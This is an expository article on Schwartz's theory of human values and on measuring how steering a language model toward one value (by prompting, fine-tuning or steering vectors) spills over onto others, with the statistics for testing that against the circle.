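# How steering a language model toward one human value shifts its other values

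## Schwartz's circle of values and the ways to steer a language model

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the theory of basic human values, which describes the broad goals that guide people's choices and how those goals support or conflict with one another. He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values across from each other. Researchers who study large language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, use the theory because developers can now shift the values that a model's answers express, and shifting one value may shift others.

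A developer might want a model to play a tough negotiator in a training exercise. She steers it toward power, which in Schwartz's vocabulary means control or dominance over people and resources, and its answers become more domineering, as she intended. The answers may also express less benevolence, or concern for the welfare of people close at hand, which she did not set out to change. That drop would be spillover, a change in a value other than the target value, the one the developer meant to raise. People who score high on power over others are unlikely to score high on benevolence too, as Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) note in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. Testing whether a model behaves in the same way requires a list of values, an order for them, a way to steer the model and a way to measure the result.

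### The values and their order

Schwartz defined a basic value as a goal that guides the lives of people or groups across situations, and that some consider more important than others do. A person who values security, for example, considers it when choosing a job, a street to live on or a party to vote for, whereas an attitude concerns one particular thing. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, add that values affect behaviour through trade-offs. An act usually serves some values at the expense of others, so behaviour depends on how much a person cares about each value relative to the others involved.

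In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise. He derived 10 values from three requirements that all humans face: their needs as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. The table follows the order of the circle, so its first and last rows are also neighbours on the circle.

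| Higher-order group | The 10 values of 1992 | The 19 values of the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
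| Self-enhancement | Achievement: personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power: status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance; power–resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Security–personal; security–societal |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for custom and religion | Tradition |
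| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–nature; universalism–concern; universalism–tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Benevolence–caring; benevolence–dependability |

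The change from 10 values to 19 divided the same circle more finely rather than adding nine new motives. Schwartz had written in 1992 that his partition of the circle was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it. He thought of values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, which can be divided into four parts or 19 depending on the precision needed. Two of the finer values do have some independence. Face covers the concern with prestige that the older definition had included in power, and humility comes from items that had fit rather awkwardly under tradition.

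Language-model research often uses a list of 20 values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) takes its list from Kiesel and colleagues (2022), who labelled the values behind written arguments. Their list keeps Schwartz's 19 values and adds "universalism: objectivity". The standard human questionnaire has no items for this twentieth value, so the people who added it used their judgment to place it on the circle, whereas human data support the placement of the other 19.

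Schwartz ordered the values around the circle by asking, for each pair, whether one act could serve both. Defying an authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation, so those two belong together, but it violates conformity, which therefore belongs far from them. It also helps to fix the order to consider whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself (hedonism, power) or for other people or institutions (tradition, universalism), and whether it protects against anxiety and threat, as security does, or expresses growth. These considerations produce the two oppositions that appear most often in the literature, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. In a summary for general readers, Schwartz (2022) calls conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism, near-universal.

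Benevolence and universalism have swapped places on the circle since 1992. The original theory put benevolence beside the conservation values and universalism beside self-direction, and the 2012 study started from that arrangement. In its data, the two were reversed in all 15 samples, though in three of them the tolerance part of universalism stayed next to self-direction. Schwartz and Cieciuch list the values in the corrected order, as does the table above. Anyone who tests a model against "the circle" has to specify which version they mean, because the order determines which self-transcendence values lie most directly opposite power.

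### How Schwartz and his colleagues found the circle in human data

A questionnaire can test the order of values that the theory predicts. Schwartz's first instrument asked people to rate abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first study covered 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. Abstract ratings worked less well with adolescents and with people who had little schooling, so Schwartz switched to portraits. In the current portrait questionnaire, each of 57 items describes in a sentence a person with some goal, and the respondent marks how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three items measure each value, without using the word "value". For power–dominance, the portraits show someone who wants people to do what she says or wants to be the one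 telling others what to do. Four of the six options express some degree of similarity and only two express dissimilarity, because most people find most values at least somewhat desirable.

Some respondents give high marks to everything, so the analyst centres the scores by subtracting each person's average mark from all of that person's marks. The centred scores show how much the person favours each value relative to the rest. The analyst then computes the correlation across all respondents for each of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 values. The correlation is positive if people who favour one value tend to favour the other, and negative if they tend to neglect the other.

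Multidimensional scaling turns the 171 correlations into a map. It places 19 points, one for each value, on a plane so that strongly correlated values lie close together and negatively correlated ones lie far apart. No flat layout can fit every pair exactly, so the program looks for the one with the least misfit. The points could fall into a few clumps or along a line, so a ring in the predicted order is evidence for the theory. The 2012 analysis slightly favoured that result by starting from the theorised circle and adjusting the points from there, but Schwartz and colleagues report very similar results when they started from a layout computed from the data.

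In the largest test, Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On the map that pools all the groups with equal weight, the 19 values appear in exactly the theorised order. They then rotated each group's map to fit the pooled one as closely as possible (Procrustes rotation) and computed an index of agreement for each of the two dimensions, counting anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which runs from social to personal values. On the second, which runs roughly from growth to self-protection, 40 matched, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) fell below 0.85, clearly outside the pattern. Agreement on the second dimension rose with a country's score on the Human Development Index. Because each group was compared with the average of the same 49 groups, the test shows that most groups resemble the average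 and that the average has the theorised order.

Three details in these data matter for a study of steering. First, the theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them, and on the human map those distances are unequal, with values in the same higher-order group clustered together. Schwartz and colleagues had warned in 2012 that values drawn opposite each other are not necessarily the ones that conflict most. Second, some values are not on the edge of the circle. Societal security lies a little toward the centre, because people who care about a stable society also tend to care about universalism more than the theory predicts. Third, the self-enhancement values, which supply the target in the negotiator case, are the hardest to measure cleanly. Achievement reached the analysts' modest standard of reliability in only 27 of the 49 groups. The statistical model that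 separates achievement, dominance and resources met all the usual criteria of fit in fewer than half of the groups before the analysts modified it. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that people living with scarcity draw fewer distinctions among kinds of self-interest.

The human data thus support the order of the values around the circle well, but the circular shape is only approximate. The circle also describes differences between people. No experimenter raised one value in the people in the 49 groups and then checked the others, but a researcher can do this with a language model in several ways.

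### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors

Prompting steers a model by adding an instruction to the text it receives. The model's internal settings stay the same, and the effect ends when the instruction is removed. Rozen and colleagues used a form of prompting that they call value anchoring. They added the words "Answer as a person that is" to the questionnaire, followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity–rules. They took these phrases from a different value questionnaire so that the model could not simply match the wording of the prompt to the wording of an item.

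Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behaviour depends, by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example answers, such as those a power-seeking person might give, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, measured against a frozen copy of the original model, and a setting limits how far the new model may drift from that copy. The changed weights apply to every later conversation, whether or not anyone mentions values.

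Steering vectors change a model's activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Many concepts seem to correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. To find a direction for power, a researcher can run the model on many answers that express power and on matching answers that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, *v*, is a steering vector. As the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength of the steering. The prompt and weights do not change, and setting *α* to zero restores the original model. Other methods learn the vector by adjusting it repeatedly until the model's output shows the desired behaviour.

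Some researchers build the steering vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, while a feature more often corresponds to one recognisable concept, which makes it easier to see what the vector contains.

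The results of both DPO and steering vectors depend heavily on the second answer in each pair. If the developer in the negotiator case contrasts domineering answers with kind ones, the procedure pushes the model directly away from kindness, so the developer has in effect asked for a fall in benevolence. Abootorabi and colleagues avoid this in their collection of about 26,000 items, each of which has a question, an answer that expresses the value, and an answer that is neutral with respect to it.

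### How researchers read off a model's values

The first method gives the model the same questionnaire that people fill in. Rozen and colleagues presented all 57 portraits in one conversation, asked only for ratings, and then centred and correlated them as they would human answers. The results can therefore be compared directly with those from the 49 cultural groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a sample of 9,590 people, in whom the questionnaire measured the 19 values consistently. But the ratings are self-descriptions, so they don't measure whether a model that rates itself as very much like a caring person considers people's interests when it answers real requests.

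Choices between two answers are a step closer to behaviour. The researcher gives the model a question with two possible answers, one of which expresses the value, and records which it favours. The model's score on that value is the share of questions on which it favours the answer expressing it. The meaning of a low score again depends on the other answer. If that answer is neutral, a drop in the benevolence score means the model has become more indifferent, but the test cannot show whether it has become hostile.

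The third method lets the model write freely and has a judge, either a person or another language model, decide which values the text expresses. This method is the closest to ordinary use, but judges can disagree. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 ratings of the values in 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people and found little agreement among the raters. Every rater thought a post saying that not all disabilities are visible strongly expressed universalism–concern, and none saw tradition in it, but they split over humility. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with the human raters even less than they agreed with one another. Judges may find a model's deliberately steered answers easier to classify than these posts, which came from people's feeds. Still, if one judge sees humility in an answer and another doesn't, only the first will report spillover onto humility.

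## What the circle predicts when one value is raised

Steering a model toward one of the 20 values leaves 19 others that may move too, and anyone who wants to test the circle needs an expected change for each of them. Abootorabi and colleagues obtain one by spacing the 20 values equally around the circle. A full turn is 360 degrees, so each step from one value to the next is 18 degrees. The predicted relation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is +1 at zero degrees, 0 at a right angle and −1 for values directly across from each other. For two values *k* steps apart, counting the shorter way round:

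predicted relation = cos(*k* × 18°)

### Raising power–dominance

The table gives the predicted shift in every other value if the developer in the negotiator case raises power–dominance. The last column gives a coarser prediction based only on Schwartz's groups.

| Steps from power–dominance | Values | Cosine | Relation by groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achievement; power–resources | +0.95 | Same group; same family |
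| 2 | Hedonism; face | +0.81 | Border values: same group or unrelated |
| 3 | Stimulation; security–personal | +0.59 | Unrelated |
| 4 | Self-direction–action; security–societal | +0.31 | Unrelated |
| 5 | Self-direction–thought; tradition | 0 | Unrelated |
| 6 | Universalism–objectivity; conformity–rules | −0.31 | Opposing; unrelated |
| 7 | Universalism–tolerance; conformity–interpersonal | −0.59 | Opposing; unrelated |
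| 8 | Universalism–nature; humility | −0.81 | Opposing; border value: opposing or unrelated |
| 9 | Universalism–concern; benevolence–dependability | −0.95 | Opposing |
| 10 | Benevolence–caring | −1.00 | Opposing |

The cosines have no unit and give only the size of each change relative to the others. If achievement gains 10 points, stimulation should gain about 6 and benevolence–caring should lose between 10 and 11. The 20 cosines, including the target's own +1, add up to zero, so the prediction is about the relative priority of the values. If all of a model's scores rose, they would contradict the prediction, but they might fit it after the researcher centred them.

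For the coarser prediction, Abootorabi and colleagues give each pair of values a distance of 1 if they belong to the same family (such as the two kinds of power), 2 if they share a higher-order group, 5 if they have no clear relation and 10 if their groups are opposed. They use only the ranking of these distances, so replacing 5 and 10 with 3 and 4 would change nothing. The border values (hedonism, face and humility) each fall between two groups, so their relation to dominance depends on which group the analyst uses.

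The cosine and group versions give different predictions for stimulation when dominance is raised. Stimulation has a cosine of +0.59 with dominance, so by cosine it should rise clearly. By group the two are unrelated, because stimulation belongs to openness to change and dominance to self-enhancement. Conformity–rules is just as unrelated to dominance by group, although its cosine is −0.31. Universalism–objectivity has the same cosine as conformity–rules, but only universalism–objectivity belongs to a group opposed to self-enhancement. If steering toward dominance raised achievement and left stimulation unchanged, the result would fit the groups better than the cosine.

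Equal spacing is an idealisation, as Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge, and some of these numbers depend heavily on it. Universalism takes up four places on the 20-value circle and stimulation one, only because researchers have divided universalism more finely. If the 10 values of 1992 were equally spaced instead, stimulation would be 108 degrees from power, and its predicted change would be −0.31 rather than +0.59. The predictions also depend on the order of the values. Abootorabi and colleagues keep benevolence beside humility, as in the original theory. In the corrected order of the 19 values, benevolence–caring is seven steps from power–dominance, with a cosine of about −0.68, and universalism–nature and universalism–concern are the values most nearly opposite power–dominance. The predictions for close neighbours and for the far side of the circle as a whole are safer to rely on than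 the number for any one value in between.

### From a correlation to an intervention

The circle comes from correlations between people, and we can't infer from the negative correlation between power and benevolence how a person's benevolence would change if she were made to care more about power. If growing up in a competitive home made people care more about power and less about benevolence, the two values would correlate negatively across adults. Persuading one adult to care more about power might still leave her benevolence unchanged.

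The prediction in the table assumes that the intervention moves the whole system of values. Suppose each person is a point on a plane, each value is a direction, and a person's score on a value is how far the point lies in that direction. If people are spread evenly around the plane, the correlation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them. Moving one person a distance *d* in the direction of dominance changes her score on a value at angle *θ* from dominance by *d* cos *θ*, as the table predicts. But an intervention might raise her dominance score without moving the point, for example by teaching her to answer the dominance items differently, and then her other scores would not change. The human correlations are consistent with both cases, so they don't show which one an intervention would produce.

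Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, argue for the premise from the way values conflict in daily life. An employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable can comply, which serves conformity, or refuse, which serves self-direction. If both values have recently become more important to her, such requests will leave her torn, and after enough of them she is likely to give up one of the values. This argument depends on repeated conflict, which a steered model has not experienced. If the model's values move together, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the human writing it learned from.

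### Experiments on people

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009). In its first experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order group, by their importance as guiding principles. Most then saw a made-up average ranking, supposedly by their fellow students, with the four values of one group in the top four places. They compared it with their own ranking, read what kind of person holds such values, and explained in writing why students might favour them. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory. Everyone then ranked 16 other values.

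On average, the made-up rankings placed the opposing values no lower than the unrelated ones, so copying them would not by itself lead students to demote the opposing values in particular. The table shows how far each group of values moved in the students' rankings. Positive numbers mean moves toward the top.

| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
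|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In each condition the promoted group rose and its opposite fell by a similar amount, while the other two groups did not differ reliably from the control. This strongly supports the premise, but a large limitation is that the experiment measured only priorities. In a ranking, some values must go down when others go up, so a student who came to care more about ambition might have moved equality down the list while caring about it as much as before. As Maio and colleagues point out, the ranking format cannot explain why the losses fell on the opposing group. If the losses had been spread evenly, a gain of 2.34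 would have lowered each of the other three groups by about 0.8. The students also ranked the second list right after the manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

The other four experiments used priming, which brings a value to mind without trying to change how much the person cares about it. In the one closest to the negotiator case, 112 students sorted words related to achievement, benevolence or food. They had five minutes for a word-search puzzle, and then the researcher asked whether they would volunteer for further studies without pay. Students who had sorted achievement words found more words and volunteered less time than the control group. Those who had sorted benevolence words volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words, though the difference in words found fell just short of statistical significance.

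The remaining experiments gave less clear results. When 58 students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, those primed with security reached for the cleaning wipes sooner than those primed with self-direction. In a quiz experiment with 60 students, the self-direction group asked for the answers to 46% of the questions they couldn't answer, compared with 24% for the security group. In both studies the primed groups differed from each other but not significantly from the control group, so it is hard to tell whether behaviour tied to one value rose or behaviour tied to the other fell. An experiment with 116 students found that tradition words made people less inclined to deny their faults and stimulation words made them more inclined to, but neither affected how they rated their strengths. None of the four experiments measured behaviour tied to unrelated values.

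Priming research also met with doubts in the following years. In RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), a blog discussion hosted by a British learned society, Maio and the psychologist Tim Kasser replied that sweeping doubts about priming made little sense. Their reply is reasonable, but it is an opinion and adds no new data. The experiment on changing values deserves more weight here than the priming studies because it measured all four groups, and because steering a model resembles changing a value more than reminding someone of it.

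### Changes within people over time

Bardi and colleagues studied how people's values changed in ordinary life. In their first study, they gave a value questionnaire to 811 secondary-school students in and around Germany at the beginning and end of a school year. They calculated how much each student's score on each of the 10 values had changed, then mapped which changes went together. The changes fell almost exactly into the order of the circle, except that achievement swapped places with power, and universalism with benevolence. The second swap matches the corrected order that Schwartz's group later adopted.

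The pattern was less clear among British university students. In a sample of 129, followed from the start of the first year to the start of the second, changes in achievement belonged to neither of the two main dimensions. In another sample of 119, followed for only three months, students who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism, its neighbour on the circle, less (a correlation of −0.26). Even in the school sample, the two dimensions accounted for only 36% of the variation in the changes, so much of the change may not follow the circle.

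These studies compare people with their earlier selves, which brings the evidence a step closer to an intervention. Still, nobody set out to raise a particular value, and an event such as leaving home could have shifted several at once. The researchers also centred the scores, so when one value rose, the others had to fall on average, though centring cannot explain why the falls followed the pattern the circle predicts. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, a later study of young people by Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, links change to values that fit together poorly beforehand, as one would expect if conflict among values helps to drive change.

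*Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) provides a partial counterexample. In its first study, 124 students rated how important values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in the future. Those who rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement reported that both rose steadily, although the two should conflict. Students who rated conservation values reported no such rise, so the result is not just a habit of giving later periods higher ratings. The students were describing their own perceptions, and may have been wrong about how their values change. But ratings can all rise together, unlike the rankings used in Maio's earlier experiment. Whether opposing values must fall may therefore depend on whether their importance is measured absolutely or relative to other values.

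### How much the prediction claims

A finding of circular spillover might support three separate claims: that the changes have the predicted signs, that they come in the predicted order, and that their sizes follow the cosine curve.

The circle predicts that raising one value also raises its close neighbours and lowers the values across from it. The human experiment supports this for people's priorities among values. The prediction would be wrong for a language model if raising dominance regularly lowered achievement or raised benevolence–caring, and raising other values produced similar reversals. One exceptional pair would not refute it, because the values that conflict most need not be exactly opposite. Values such as stimulation can't test it either, because whether they should rise or fall depends on how the values are spaced around the circle.

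The order of values around the circle also predicts that changes become less positive or more negative with each step away from the target. This prediction would fail if, across many targets, values three steps away regularly rose more than the target's immediate neighbours. Bardi and colleagues' maps give it some support, though only from changes that happened to occur together. The order can hold even if opposing values don't fall as predicted. For example, raising dominance might lift every value, achievement most and benevolence–caring least.

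The cosine curve also predicts the relative sizes of the changes. It is nearly flat close to the target and its opposite, and steep between them. The prediction drops by 0.31 from the fifth step to the sixth but by only 0.05 from the ninth to the tenth. A straight decline from +1 to −1 would give the same signs and order and never differ from the cosine by more than about 0.21, so only precise measurements could tell the two apart. A straight line, or a sudden drop at the border of a higher-order group, would refute the cosine curve but not Schwartz's theory, which predicts only the order. Maio and colleagues note that when researchers correlate the 10 values with some other trait, the results often form a wave around the circle. That makes a smooth curve plausible, but their experiment compared only whole groups of values, so it cannot show whether the effects of an intervention follow such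 a curve.

The geometry also implies that lowering a value should mirror raising it. If *d* is negative, every predicted change reverses its sign, so lowering dominance should raise benevolence–caring. Maio and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that discrimination might decrease if people either valued benevolence more or valued achievement less. They did not test the effect of lowering a value, since all five of their experiments promoted or activated values. A person who stops caring about control over others may become indifferent, without caring more about anyone's welfare. Limits on scores can also make the effects uneven. If a model already chooses the benevolent answer on 95% of questions, lowering dominance can add at most five percentage points to its benevolence score, while raising dominance could subtract far more. An uneven result would therefore count against the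 circle only if the model's score had room to move in both directions.

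## How spillover is measured and tested against the circle

To test the circle on a language model, a researcher steers the model toward each value in turn and measures all the values each time. The results form a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each value steered and a column for each value measured. Each entry is the change from the unsteered model. With 20 values, the 20 entries on the diagonal measure how far each target value moved, and the other 380 measure spillover.

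### Building a transfer matrix

This example of the procedure uses invented numbers and four values, one from each higher-order group. In order around the circle, the values are power, security, benevolence and self-direction, so power lies opposite benevolence and security opposite self-direction. The researcher first gives the unsteered model a set of two-answer questions for each value. The model favours the answer expressing power on 40% of the power questions, and its scores for security, benevolence and self-direction are 60%, 80% and 70%. The researcher then steers the model toward power and repeats the questions. The scores are now 55%, 66%, 82% and 74%. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones gives the first row of the matrix, and steering toward each of the other three values gives the remaining rows.

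| Steered toward | Power | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +15 | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Security | +6 | +15 | +4 | +2 |
| Benevolence | +2 | +4 | +15 | +6 |
| Self-direction | +4 | +2 | +6 | +15 |

The order of the changes fits the circle, because the opposing value gains least in every row. But the circle predicts that the opposing value should fall, and it rose by 2 points. The matrix is symmetric, as the circle predicts, because the angle between power and benevolence is the same in both directions. A matrix measured on a real model may not be symmetric. Steering toward power might lower benevolence by 10 points while steering toward benevolence lowers power by only 2, and a researcher who averages the two entries will miss the difference.

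### Centring the matrix

Raw entries depend on more than the relation between two values. Some steering vectors are strong enough to raise a whole row, and some values are easy to raise, which lifts a whole column. Abootorabi and colleagues remove both effects by subtracting the row and column averages. In the invented matrix, the spillover entries in each row average 4, so +6, +4 and +2 become +2, 0 and −2. Each column then averages zero, so subtracting the column averages changes nothing.

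After centring, the entry for benevolence under steering toward power is −2, although the steered model chose the benevolent answer more often than before. A negative entry in a centred matrix means that a value gained less than expected from its row and column. The value may have fallen, stayed the same or risen, so a claim that steering toward power suppressed benevolence needs to be supported by the raw entry.

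Including the diagonal can make this worse. With the target's own +15 in the row, the average is 6.75, and subtracting it puts even security, which rose by 6 points, below zero. Abootorabi and colleagues define transfer only for pairs of different values, so they presumably leave the diagonal out.

### Reducing the matrix to one number

With 380 entries, a researcher needs a summary of how well the whole matrix fits the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues' main one, which they call TWTM, multiplies each centred entry by the cosine that the circle predicts for that pair and averages the products:

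TWTM = (1/380) × Σ *R*(A, B) × cos(*k* × 18°)

Here *R*(A, B) is the centred change in value B when the model is steered toward value A, *k* is the number of steps between them, and the sum runs over all pairs of different values. Gains in values near the target and losses in values opposite it both raise TWTM. With four values, neighbours are 90 degrees apart and have a cosine of zero, so only the four opposing entries affect the sum. Each contributes −2 × −1 = 2, and the total of 8 divided by 12 entries gives a TWTM of +0.67. Without centring, each opposing entry contributes +2 × −1 = −2 and TWTM is −0.67, so the same model answers are evidence for or against the circle depending on whether the researcher centres the changes.

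TWTM is measured in percentage points and has no fixed maximum. If spillover among 20 values followed the cosine exactly, with each target's opposite losing 10 points, TWTM would be about 4.7. Doubling all the changes would double TWTM, so a stronger steering method gets a higher score for the same pattern. In Abootorabi and colleagues' own data, TWTM tended to rise with the gain on the target value, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 14 combinations of method and model.

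Their second summary, binwise monotonic decay or BMD, ignores size. It sorts the 380 centred entries into ten bins by their distance from the target, from one step to ten, and takes the average *μ*(*k*) of each bin. Then it computes

BMD = −Spearman(*k*, *μ*(*k*))

Spearman's correlation replaces the numbers in two lists with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. BMD is +1 if the average falls with every step away from the target and −1 if it rises with every step. A fall of a hundredth of a point per step gives the same BMD as a fall of a whole point, so BMD has to be read alongside TWTM or the raw averages. BMD also uses only ten numbers, and ten numbers unrelated to distance from the target would give a BMD above 0.33 or below −0.33 about a third of the time.

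A third option compares the pairs of values directly, without bins. The researcher computes Spearman's correlation between the observed relation and the predicted cosine across all pairs. For the invented matrix, the correlation is high (0.87) even though no value fell, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the changes, not their signs.

Abootorabi and colleagues apply this last statistic mainly to the steering vectors. They subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each one and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 190 observed similarities to compare with the 190 predicted ones. A high correlation means that the vectors for compatible values point in similar directions inside the model. But the vectors could form a circle while the model's answers change in some other pattern, so only the transfer matrix measures spillover.

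### Maps from questionnaire answers

Rozen and colleagues followed the human research more closely. They gave each model the questionnaire 300 times for each type of prompt, treated each run as one respondent, and correlated the 19 values across runs. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map of 19 points, which they compared with the map from the 49 cultural groups.

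Two such maps can show the same arrangement and still look different, because scaling fixes only the distances between points and leaves the map free to turn or flip. Procrustes matching removes that freedom. It shifts and rotates the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one, and the misfit is whatever distance remains:

misfit = Σ |*h*(*i*) − *m*(*i*)|²

where *h*(*i*) is the position of value *i* on the human map and *m*(*i*) its position on the model's map after matching. The usual version also brings both maps to a standard size, so that the misfit runs from 0 for identical maps to 1. On that scale, shuffling the 19 labels at random gives an average misfit of a little over 0.9, which is a more useful reference point than 1.

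The important test of a model's map is whether its labels come in the right order. Its roundness is weak evidence, because scaling tends to spread 19 points into rough rings on a flat page even when every pair of values has the same correlation. The method also needs runs that differ from one another. Gemma 2 27B, one of the six models, gave such uniform answers in one condition that some values had no variance, and Rozen and colleagues could not compute the correlations.

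Spacing the values equally around the circle is convenient but not necessary if a researcher has enough runs. R-universe's *Evaluating Circumplex Structure* describes Browne's circular process model, which estimates an angle for each scale from the data. The model also estimates how closely each scale follows the circle as a whole, which would suit values such as societal security that lie toward the centre of the human map.

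### What centring does to questionnaire scores

Rozen and colleagues centred the scores in each run. Centring is sensible for comparing respondents, but it creates artificial changes when used to measure an intervention. Suppose steering raises one of ten values by 2 points on the six-point scale and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average of the ten rises by 0.2, so after centring, the target has gone up by 1.8 and each of the other values has gone down by 0.2. The model then appears to care less about those nine values, even though its answers about them did not change.

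Centring can also make a rise look like a fall. If the target value gains 2 points and each of the other nine gains 1, the average rises by 1.1, so the change in each of the nine is −0.1 after centring.

The correlations change too. Take *k* values whose scores are independent and equally variable. Once they are centred, the scores in each run add up to zero, so their sum never varies. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. If each centred score has variance *V* and each pair has covariance *C*, then

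*kV* + *k*(*k* − 1)*C* = 0, so *C*/*V* = −1/(*k* − 1)

Unrelated values therefore acquire an expected correlation of −0.11 if there are ten of them and −0.06 if there are 19. For the four higher-order groups it is −0.33, which readers could easily mistake for a conflict between values. The same algebra applies to steering vectors, so 20 unrelated vectors of equal length have an average cosine of about −0.05 after centring.

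Neither effect can produce a circular pattern, because the loss of 0.2 points is the same for neighbours and opposites, and the negative correlation is the same for every pair. A centred profile is therefore good evidence of which values gained relative to others, but poor evidence that any value fell. The simplest precaution is to report the raw changes beside the centred ones.

### Testing the pattern against chance

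Even a meaningless matrix will fit the circle a little by chance, so a correlation needs a significance test. Abootorabi and colleagues use standard tests that treat the 190 pairs as independent observations. But only 20 vectors produce the pairs, and each vector appears in 19 of them. If the vector for tradition is inaccurate, all 19 of its similarities are distorted. The similarities also constrain one another. If power is very similar to achievement and achievement is very similar to hedonism, power cannot be very dissimilar to hedonism. The 190 pairs therefore hold less information than 190 independent observations would, and the ordinary p-value (the probability of a fit at least this good if there were no real relation) is too small.

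The standard calculation gives p-values that are too small, by an amount that depends on the matrix. The best correlation in the main test is about 0.51, with a calculated p-value below one in 10 trillion. That p-value is too small to be taken literally, but the correlation may still be strong evidence of a real relation.

A permutation test avoids the false assumption that the matrix entries are independent. The researcher computes the chosen statistic, shuffles the names of the 20 values on the theoretical circle, and computes it again. Each shuffle has to apply to rows and columns together, so that a value has the same new name whether it is steered or measured. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of all 10,000 results, including the original, that fit at least as well as the original. The model's matrix stays the same throughout, so any dependence among its entries affects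 the shuffled results as much as the original. The same test works for TWTM, BMD and the Procrustes misfit.

The invented four-value matrix is too small for the test to prove anything. Four labels can be arranged around a circle in 24 ways, but turning or flipping the circle doesn't change the order, so only three orders are distinct. The true order fits best of the three, which gives a p-value of one in three, the lowest possible with four values. Twenty values have about 60 quadrillion distinct orders, so a much lower p-value is possible.

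The statistician Nathan Mantel introduced the procedure in *The Detection of Disease Clustering and a Generalized Regression Approach* (1967) to test whether cancer cases that were close together in space were also close together in time. Researchers in other fields then used it to compare two tables of distances between the same items. Schnell (1985), for example, used it to test whether sunbirds that live near each other have similar songs. According to UW Pressbooks' *Mantel Test*, the second table can also be a prediction fixed before seeing the data. The circle of values is such a prediction. The number of shuffles limits the precision of the result. According to UCLA OARC, a statistics help service, one widely used program runs 99 by default, so at that setting it can't give a p-value below 0.01.

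Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie designed a version of the randomization test for hypotheses about order in *Evaluating Order Hypotheses within Proximity Matrices* (1987). Psychologists have used it mostly on John Holland's theory of vocational interests, which arranges six interests in a hexagon. The theory predicts that neighbours on the hexagon correlate more strongly than interests two steps apart, which in turn correlate more strongly than opposites. That makes 72 comparisons between pairs. The researcher counts how many hold in the data, then relabels the interests at random to see how many would hold by chance. The program *RANDALL* does this calculation. For 20 values there would be 16,200 comparisons. The comparisons use no cosines, so the test suits a theory that, like Schwartz's, specifies only an order.

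Data sometimes fail this test. In *The Structural Validity of Holland's R-I-A-S-E-C Model*, Du Toit and de Bruin applied it to young black South African men and women from two provinces, and the hexagon fitted all four groups poorly.

Passing the test does not establish that the values form a circle. Hutchinson and Myors (2001), in *Testing Holland's Hexagon*, point out that the test compares one circular order only with other circular orders. Data with a different structure can therefore score very well, and they give several examples. This can also happen with Schwartz's values. Suppose a model's 20 values formed two groups, each taking up half of the circle, with a similarity of +1 within a group and −1 between groups. There would be no order within either group, and the pattern might reflect only a contrast between nice and nasty answers. The correlation with the predicted cosines would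 still be about 0.55, slightly higher than the best that Abootorabi and colleagues report, and a permutation test would easily rule out chance.

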